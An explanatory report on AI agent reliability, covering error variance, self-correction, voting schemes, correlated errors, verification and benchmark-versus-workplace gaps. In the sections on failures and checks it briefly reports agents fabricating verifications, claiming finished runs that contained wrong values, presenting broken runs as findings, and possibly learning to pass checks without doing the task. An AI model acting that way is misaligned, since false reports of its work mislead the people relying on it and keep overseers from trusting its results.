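In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions such as whether they would object to being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

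In every setting, incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In almost every run, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected, although the researchers chose this example because it was extreme.

Models naturally make more mistakes on harder tasks, but that doesn't automatically raise the share of mistakes that comes from variance. On a single pass-or-fail task, that share falls as failures become more common. The finding is therefore a real observation about these models and tasks, although critics called it obvious.

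Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty, rather than the length of reasoning, could explain this pattern. To account for this, the researchers compared the shorter half of the answers to each question with the longer half. The longer answers were considerably more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. They concluded that as models think for longer, their errors become less consistent, even when difficulty stays the same.

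One critic proposed another explanation, that for some questions short arguments may be able to support only one plausible answer, while long arguments can support several. The questions themselves would then make longer answers vary more, whichever model wrote them. A model may also think longer in runs where it is unsure. To find out whether length itself causes inconsistency, researchers would have to control how long a model reasons.

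Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, which improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This is evidence against the simple view that more thinking makes a model erratic. Larger budgets may help by leaving room to go back and correct mistakes, though the companies don't disclose how the budgets work.

Faulty answer keys could also contribute to the pattern, though the researchers assumed their tests had none. If a key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time is marked wrong every time, so its error looks like pure bias. Such cases would make up a larger share of the errors on easy questions, where models make few real mistakes, and would make those errors look especially consistent.

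The findings on model size are weaker. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest, and the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on the general-knowledge test.

A second critic accused Hägele and colleagues of emphasising the results that suited their theory. For Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The researchers answered that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two other settings, the survey and an experiment with very small models. But the survey measured opinions, and the small models were a special case. In their revised summary, the researchers call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent", which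 describes the evidence better than the original emphasis did.

### Teaching small models to imitate an optimiser

The experiment with small models tested whether a model first learns the right goal or first learns to pursue a goal dependably. The researchers wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function by moving towards it in small steps. They recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained models to predict the next step as a string of digits. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

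Each trained model then had to find the lowest point by itself, taking 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting positions. Each step started where the previous one ended, so small errors could accumulate. Larger models finished closer to the target, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned what the target was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

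This experiment is only loosely related to whether an agent gives different results when it repeats a task. The small models always chose the most likely next digit, so the same starting position always led to the same end point, and the variance came only from differences between starting positions. A critic also argued that the experiment provides little evidence about goals, because a small model that misses the target lacks ability and hasn't adopted a different goal.

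The researchers replied that trends in small models have often continued in much larger ones. That has been true of overall error, but the ratio of variance to bias is a different quantity. The experiment also covers only about a hundredfold range of model sizes, on a single function with four variables.

### What the share of variance means for retries

Most of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence". In ordinary use, an incoherent agent is confused and ineffective. Under the paper's definition, a nearly perfect model with a variance of 0.001 and an even smaller bias would be highly incoherent. A broken program that always printed the same wrong answer would be perfectly coherent. The researchers accepted the second example, renamed their measure "error-incoherence", and clarified in their revised summary that it describes the make-up of errors, not how common they are.

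With that definition, the results don't support a ceiling on reliability. Variance can make up a larger share of error even while it falls, and total error fell as models grew. The experiments could support a ceiling only if variance stopped falling in absolute terms on tasks of fixed difficulty, and they didn't show that.

The results are more relevant to how much computation is needed, because repeated attempts can reduce the error that comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the older model in the worked example, averaging ten answers would cut the error from 0.40 to about 0.29, using ten times the computation. For the newer model, it would cut the error from 0.04 to about 0.011.

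If larger models' remaining errors do come mostly from variance, users can get more reliable results by paying for more attempts. This doesn't work when the first attempt does something irreversible, such as paying a customer's refund.

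## Can agents catch and repair mistakes?

An agent's mistake can sometimes be corrected if a second attempt is possible. The model can reread its work and change what looks wrong, or use external feedback, such as a failed test, an error message or a proof checker's rejection. Its operators can also run it many times and compare the answers, which doesn't require the model to detect a mistake within any single run.

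These methods use different information. Unlike rereading, a failed test gives a model information it lacked when it made the mistake, although rereading may still help by giving the model a fresh look. Comparing runs helps only where the runs differ, so it misses errors that appear in every run.

### Rereading without help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could improve their answers by reviewing them. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds of review. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

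Earlier studies had reported large gains from nearly the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the answer key, which the earlier researchers had used to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% and GPT-3.5's to 89.7%. Some of this improvement requires no insight, since a model that learns its answer was wrong can rule out that option and guess again.

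Whether rereading helps depends on how many answers it fixes and how many it spoils. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability a, and that it then fixes a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones. Its accuracy becomes

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

If a model has accuracy a, and a review fixes a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones, the review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than ad. At 50% accuracy, r only has to exceed d. At 95%, the model has nineteen right answers for every wrong one, so r must be more than nineteen times d. The more accurate a model is, the better it has to be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones for a review to raise accuracy.

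Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on harder mathematics problems. When the model revised its answers, it corrected about 10% of its wrong ones but made 30% of its right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

The first attempt to solve this was fine-tuning the model on examples of successful corrections, which gained at most 1.8 points. Some versions of the model learned to give their best answer on the first try and then change almost nothing. The training also taught the model to fix the mistakes in the examples, which differed from the ones it made after training.

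Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning to train a model on mistakes it has just made. In the first stage, the researchers reward a correct second answer while keeping the first close to what the untrained model would write. In the second stage, they reward both answers and add a bonus if the second improves on the first. The trained model's second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is larger because it is measured against the untrained model, whose second answers were 11.2 points less accurate than its first. SCoRe needs an answer key only during training, so the result shows that a model can learn to correct itself modestly without outside help.

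### Errors that models fix only in other people's work

A model may leave an error in place because it doesn't know how to correct it, or because it fails to use knowledge it has. To separate these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presented models with the same error in two places. One version put the error in the user's message, and the other inserted it into the model's own unfinished answer and let the model continue. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial sums to faulty steps in long solutions.

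Fourteen open models that answer without extended reasoning reached the right answer, on average, only about a third as often when an error appeared to be their own as when the same error appeared in a user's message. The average reduction, called the "blind spot", was 64.5%.

Tsui found a likely cause in the training data. In ordinary training sets, the typical example answer contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer to write and reward polished text. Data from reasoning models contained dozens of these words per example. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples from reasoning models shrank its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, shrank the blind spot by 89% on average. This raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, almost the same as that of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Reasoning models had little or no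 blind spot to begin with.

So part of the weakness that Huang and colleagues found came from how companies trained their models, and newer training has largely removed it. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so its scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The inserted errors were also unusually easy to catch. When Tsui presented errors that models had made naturally as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they did not know enough to recognise the rest. A second copy of the same model reviewing the work would therefore miss most of these errors.

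### How often agents recover during a task

Agents have an advantage in catching mistakes over a model that rereads an essay, because they can see the effects of their actions. If an agent types a city into the wrong field, the next screenshot shows the error. On desktop tasks, Duan and colleagues found that agents typically noticed an error after about one step and had repaired it after two, though one repair took 78 steps.

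Newer models also recover more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors on these tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. The gap was just as large on tasks where both had made errors. The newer model also made about half as many errors per run. Together, these improvements cut unrepaired errors from 1.05 per run to 0.35, and better repair contributed almost as much to the drop as making fewer errors did.

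Agents usually failed when they left any error unrepaired. They completed 60% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 18% of those on which they repaired only some, and 21% of those on which they repaired none. Runs with partial repairs contain at least two errors, so they were probably harder to begin with. Still, repairing only some errors may be no better than repairing none.

Small models recover much less. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of runs on one set of long tasks with many tool calls, and in 96% of runs on another. It later repaired about 19% of its wrong steps, and it repaired every error in only about 14% of the runs that contained one.

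Even an agent that notices a problem may fix the wrong thing. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem in 29, but no response fully removed the original error. Typically the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief and soon got stuck again in a slightly different way. Successful repairs would be rare in any sample of failed runs. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it after a restore.

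### A million steps without a mistake

With voting, no agent needs to notice its own error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Models working alone had failed beyond five or six disks.

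The researchers' system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. The model sees the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history. It replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one reply has appeared three more times than any other, then passes that position to the next call. It also discards any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long replies usually signaled confusion. The system made every move correctly.

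To see why this works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that the votes are independent and that all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. The first probability divided by the second is always (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever w is. The odds of a correct decision are therefore

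(p / (1 − p))^k

At an error rate of one in a thousand, the odds that a single vote is correct are 999 to 1, and MAKER would make about 1,049 wrong moves on average in the full puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the odds to about a million to one and gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution. A lead of three raises the odds to about a billion to one and the chance to 99.9%. The table shows what a 95% chance would require at other error rates.

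| Chance that one vote is wrong | Lead required | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 |
| 45% | 84 | 840 |

Unless the model is close to guessing, longer tasks need few extra votes per move to stay reliable. At a 1% error rate, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote allows a task 99 times as long. Without voting, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting each step right, so a model with the same error rate has only an even chance of completing 69 steps.

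The saving depends on splitting the task into very small pieces. If each call had to produce 100 moves, two calls would agree only if they matched on all 100. With a 1% error rate per move, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that the whole job would cost about 2.7 times as much with 100-move pieces as with single moves, and about 150 times as much with 500-move pieces.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because it came already divided into steps, each step has exactly one right answer under the given strategy, and the current position contains all the information the model needs. A short conventional program could also solve it. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately gave the models a plan and tested only whether they could carry it out. In a preliminary experiment, they had agents divide up multiplication problems themselves and vote on the divisions. With enough votes, the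 agents always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly and were right about 95% of the time with six-digit numbers. That is still far from dividing up a research project, where nobody knows the steps in advance and two good plans may have nothing in common.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

The derivation assumes that votes are independent, but they were not for one of the million moves. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong replies, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and treated disk 14 as the top of a peg when the top was disk 2. It chose the same illegal move each time but wrote the resulting position in two different ways. MAKER counts only exact matches, so the wrong votes went to two different answers, which helped the right one win.

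Voting can even make errors more likely. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some step and the right answer otherwise, and voting continues until one answer leads by k votes, the odds of choosing the right answer are (0.4/0.6)^k. With a lead of three, the chance of getting that step right falls from 40% to 23%. In a million-step task, one such step is enough to ruin the result.

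*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, a 2026 paper on combining agents' answers, gives the general formula. Suppose N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of the share of right votes is then

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The variance shrinks towards zero as N grows if ρ is zero, but it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if ρ is positive. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses the same result as an effective number of votes, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.2, fifteen votes are worth about four independent ones, and adding more votes can never raise that above five.

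When the votes come from runs of one model, they are correlated because some questions are harder than others. With enough votes, accuracy settles at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Voting can succeed even on questions the model usually gets wrong, provided the wrong answers differ. For example, if 20% of runs give the right number and no single wrong number is as common, the right number wins.

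Models tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even across companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because when the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error.

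Shared errors also make voting less accurate in professional subjects. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A vote among all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Giving weaker models equal votes can explain only part of the gap, because 15 models that were each right just 75% of the time would reach a correct majority on 98% of questions if their errors were independent.

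A model that checks another model's work has the same problem. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers to grade other models and found that the graders gave weaker models too much credit, especially models from the grader's own company. Suppose a grader also misses half of the questions another model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those. It would approve 30% of the other model's errors.

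### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

A check helps more when it relies on something other than a model's judgement. Albayaydh and colleagues review work on a benchmark in which agents plan multi-day trips under many constraints, such as a budget. GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models about 10%. When researchers added outside critics and programs that formally check the constraints, the best system reached about 65%. A program that adds up the prices can detect that a plan is over budget, which gives the agent much more useful feedback than a general request to look again.

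Without such a check, extra attempts may be useless. The same review describes a study of ten agents in which running each agent several times did not reliably help, because the agents could not identify which attempts had worked.

Mathematics has the best checks, and OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows that they help but don't catch every mistake before publication. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them.

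About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For these roughly 325 papers, readers can leave the steps of the proof to the computer, as long as someone confirms that the code states the theorem the paper announces. Nearly 400 papers had no such code. If an expert needed two days to check each one, one person would need about 800 working days, or more than three years, to check them all. A proof checker would reject errors such as a wrong sign, which a tired reader can miss. The three withdrawals don't measure the error rate, since the papers had been public for only a day.

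The quality of a check matters most when an agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share s of its attempts and tries again until a check accepts the result. If the check accepts every good result but also a share f of the bad ones, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

(1 − s)f / (s + (1 − s)f)

| Agent's success rate | Wrong results accepted, if the check misses 10% of failures | Wrong results accepted, if it misses 1% |
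|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% |

A reviewer who catches nine in ten failures is good enough for an agent that usually succeeds, but if the agent succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the same reviewer would approve about ten bad results for every good one. More retries don't change this ratio. A formal proof checker misses almost no faulty steps, so a company can profitably let a model try thousands of problems even though it will fail at most of them. Ordinary software tests check only some of what a program should do, so the same strategy would produce many programs that pass the tests but don't work.

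Agents need more feedback on long tasks than a pass or fail at the end. Chen and colleagues conclude from their review that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. A fail doesn't show the agent where the mistake is, and there are far more steps to check after a five-hundred-step task than after a five-step one.

### Failures that look like successes

Retries also depend on someone knowing that an attempt has failed. Of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, 72 (about three quarters) ended with a wrong answer that looked like finished work, and 23 ended with no answer.

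In a quarter of the runs, the original error was a fabrication, such as a made-up fact, an invented search result or a check that no agent had carried out. In one run, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In others, an agent gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path or password-like key, and the tool still reported success.

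The software around the model can also hide a failure. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that a content filter had cut off 26 of them. In 25 of those, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Anyone who saw only that answer would have mistaken the interrupted run for an error in the model's reasoning.

An agent's own report is therefore a poor way to decide whether to retry a task. As described earlier, Pakhomov and colleagues' agents declared hundreds of runs finished even though they contained wrong values. It is better to check the result itself against a definition of success written before the agent started. If the task was to book a flight, the check would search the airline's records for the booking. This catches honest mistakes, but an agent may learn to pass the check without doing the task.

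### Where repair removes the limit and where it adds a cost

Whether errors still limit what agents can do depends on how fast the work of repairing them grows with task length. As calculated earlier, redoing whole tasks takes exponentially more work as they get longer, whereas a reliable check after every short piece keeps the work per step constant. Voting on small independent steps falls between the two but much closer to the second, because the number of votes per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

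Repair can therefore remove the limit on task length when the steps are small, the checks are quick and accurate, and the agent can undo its mistakes. Formal proofs fit this description well, as do parts of programming, such as rewriting a function whose correct behaviour is already known. The agent must also succeed at each step at least occasionally, because checks and retries cannot supply an idea that the model never has.

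When a person has to check an agent's work, unreliability adds a cost, as in the earlier example of $30 checks. Better agents reduce this cost because fewer attempts need checking, but even a perfect agent can't eliminate it while people still check every result. If checking a result takes a tenth as long as doing the work, agents can cut human time by at most a factor of ten until people trust them enough to check only a sample.

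Mistakes remain hard to repair when an action can't be undone, and hard to catch early when checking the work takes as long as doing it. For example, a company can't quickly test a decision to spend a year on one research programme instead of another, because testing it means doing the year's work. Ten copies of a model can vote on the decision, but if they all learned from similar data, they may choose the same programme for the same bad reason.

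## How far does unreliability limit agents in real research work?

A benchmark gives an agent clear instructions, the files it needs and a definite test of success. Work inside a company often lacks at least one of these. A researcher may ask for "a faster version" of a program without saying how much accuracy they would give up, or forget to mention that a colleague already tried the obvious method and it failed.

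OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released data on how well agents do work given to them by the companies' own staff. The agents do much worse on this work than METR's time horizons would suggest, but unreliability explains only part of the difference.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI studies the real tasks its researchers give to coding agents. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and the company groups tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, as *Research acceleration* (2026) explained in September. Its November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, compared October with March. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

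| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI also says that it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the table, because OpenAI's claim is about what agents can do at all when someone directs them, while the table shows how often they succeed alone at much shorter tasks.

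Agents completed some of the other 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks after a researcher stepped in. These tasks did not count as unaided, even if the agent would have finished without help. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded at more than 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, with or without help. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. The help could have been anything from a one-line answer to an hour of debugging.

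The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate substantially. Suppose a classifier labels 32 of 100 tasks as successes, 38 as failures and 30 as uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

Changes in what researchers delegate could also raise or lower the success rates. If researchers learned which tasks agents could handle and kept the rest for themselves, success would rise even if agents did not improve. If they gave better agents harder work, success would rise more slowly than ability. Suppose that 90% of the tasks in March were routine and 10% were hard, and that agents succeeded at 25% of the routine tasks and 5% of the hard ones, for an average of 23%. If those rates then rose to 65% and 27% while the mix shifted to half routine and half hard, the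 new average would be 46%. With the original mix, it would have been 61%.

Some evidence suggests that people have become more ambitious in what they ask of agents. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found a similar change among outside users. The share of individual users who made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but neither finding shows whether tasks of the same length became harder.

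Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Task length may explain some of this difference. A log-logistic curve through the two October figures in the table gives success rates of 79% for 18-minute tasks and 25% for 12-hour tasks. An agent could also score well at monitoring without detecting any problems. If nothing is wrong in four out of five training runs, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 80% of the time.

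Agents seem to do well at troubleshooting, where it is usually obvious whether a repair worked because the broken experiment runs again. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team ended its office hours.

Researchers find these imperfect agents very useful. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to have the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical, but respondents would be unlikely to answer this way if failures cancelled out most of the benefit.

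Anthropic measures its agents' work differently from OpenAI. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the two companies' figures can't be used to rank their agents. A six-hour task that an agent mostly completed after two corrections could count towards Anthropic's 26%, but not as an unaided success at OpenAI.

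### Why benchmark horizons are so much longer

Naam uses the OpenAI and Google data to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overestimate agents. The benchmark figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Naam converts ECI scores into METR time horizons and compares them with the horizons that the companies' internal data imply. The ratios mentioned earlier, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, compare these two horizons for the same models at 80% success.

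Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but these use the 26.7-hour estimate mentioned earlier for the most capable model on September 1, 2026. They imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal quotes an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare like with like. They imply benchmark horizons of roughly six to nine hours, within the 3.5 to 9 hours estimated earlier from METR's own results.

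The internal horizons are harder to establish because OpenAI's reported success rates on tasks of two to eight hours are far below 80%, so estimating an 80% horizon requires extrapolating to much shorter tasks. The next table does this with a log-logistic curve, assuming that the two groups of tasks took 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
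| Horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This simple method gives the same 16 minutes as the adjusted figure. It also reproduces Naam's finding that the 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts predicted. But the result is fragile. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, because worse performance on those tasks would have made the curve steeper. Data on tasks of 10 to 60 minutes would be a much better basis for an 80% horizon.

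The 50% horizon is more dependable because it lies close to the data. The same five-point change would move it by only about 11 minutes. It grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling every five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. This figure is also rough, because it rests on two data points and delegation changed, but it doesn't suggest that progress on real work has stalled.

The gap between benchmarks and office work is also very large at 50% success. METR's benchmark horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about one working week. If that is 40 hours, and if OpenAI's researchers were using models of about that strength in October, the benchmark horizon was 18 times the internal one. That is just over four doublings, while Naam's 33-fold gap at 80% is about five. Most of the gap therefore already exists at 50% success, and requiring 80% adds only about one doubling.

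Differences in how METR and OpenAI measure task length could explain some of the rest. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may describe staff who already know the code. If so, a task that OpenAI counts as two hours might take one of METR's testers six. Correcting for that threefold difference would reduce an 18-fold gap to sixfold. The two organisations also judge success differently. A program usually scores METR's tasks against a test written beforehand, whereas OpenAI's classifier infers from a session whether the researcher got what they wanted.

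Naam's article answers three objections from critics, who suggested that ECI might not be the best measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some delegated tasks might be impossible. The Anthropic objection matters most for the ratios of 133 and 177. It matters less for the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare the same models on both sides, though it does mean neither pair describes Anthropic's agents.

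The more serious objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things nobody can do, such as making an experiment work when the underlying idea is wrong. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, agents would have completed about 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 41% of the possible four-to-eight-hour ones. The 80% horizon on possible tasks would then be about 33 minutes, twice the original estimate. Naam's gap would narrow but still be more than tenfold.

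Naam is therefore right that a 40-hour benchmark horizon is very poor evidence that an agent can do a week of a researcher's work without help. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. But the size of the gap doesn't measure unreliability, because missing information, stricter judging and impossible requests would widen it even if the agents were perfectly consistent.

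### Work that has to satisfy an employer

Epoch AI tested agents on tasks its employees do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Staff marked the results against the standards they would apply to a colleague. In the first round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the employee standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

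Agents that score 65% could finish much less than 65% of Epoch's work. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. With a 90% chance per requirement, it would meet all ten 35% of the time, and with a 95% chance, 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent or equally difficult, but the calculation shows why agents can improve steadily for a long time while finishing almost no work, and then quickly start finishing a lot.

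Epoch already partly automates one of its tasks, making simple charts. Hong and colleagues removed this task from the test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. When Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate parts of his job in February, the agents failed every task.

Agents have also improved at paid freelance work, but they still fail most of the projects they are tested on. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the index first appeared, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the gain comes from better software around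 the newer models.

Benchmarks can differ from real work even when their tasks are realistic. OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark from tasks in many occupations with the help of hundreds of experts, and GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that the economic effects of AI remained muted. Benchmark tasks must include enough information for a fair test, while employees often have to find out what the task is before they can start.

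### Unreliability, missing context and poor judgment

The internal success rates combine failures with different causes and remedies. An experimenter could separate these failures by changing one factor at a time.

| Cause of failure | How to test for it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Repeat the same request and see whether the result changes | Retries and checks |
| Missing context | Add the facts and files that a colleague would have | Better access to records |
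| Unclear instructions | Give the same request to a capable person and see whether they misunderstand it too | Questions before the work starts |
| Poor judgment | Have experts review the choices an agent makes with clear instructions and full context | Better training or human direction |

Running each task once doesn't distinguish consistent failures from intermittent ones, because an agent that always fails the same half of its tasks gets about the same score as one that fails every task half the time. Retries help only the second agent. The first may need a different fix, such as access to a missing file.

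METR's repeated runs of GPT-5, described earlier, suggest that real performance lies between these extremes, with many tasks that an agent either always or never completes. Those benchmark tasks came with full instructions. Office work is more often missing information, so a larger share of failures there may recur on every attempt.

In one of Epoch's examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. A person could easily make that mistake, but GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. It might have chosen a better limit on another attempt, so the set-up mistake may have been chance, but failing to check why a fifth of the runs had returned nothing shows poor research judgment.

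In another example, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its house style and asked it to design a graphic. Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. Missing context is an unlikely explanation, since the agent had the relevant samples. Hong and colleagues found that agents generally did worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgment than when the task was clearly defined.

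In interviews, OpenAI's researchers similarly criticised the agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop", or careless output, that agents produced. Retries don't solve this problem if the agent can't tell good work from bad, because somebody still has to read every version. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of failures on the Remote Labor Index were below professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. A program could catch many of the incomplete or malformed results and send them back, but judging whether a design is good enough for a client usually takes a person.

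### Deciding what is worth studying

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that need judgment. In one, mentioned earlier, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

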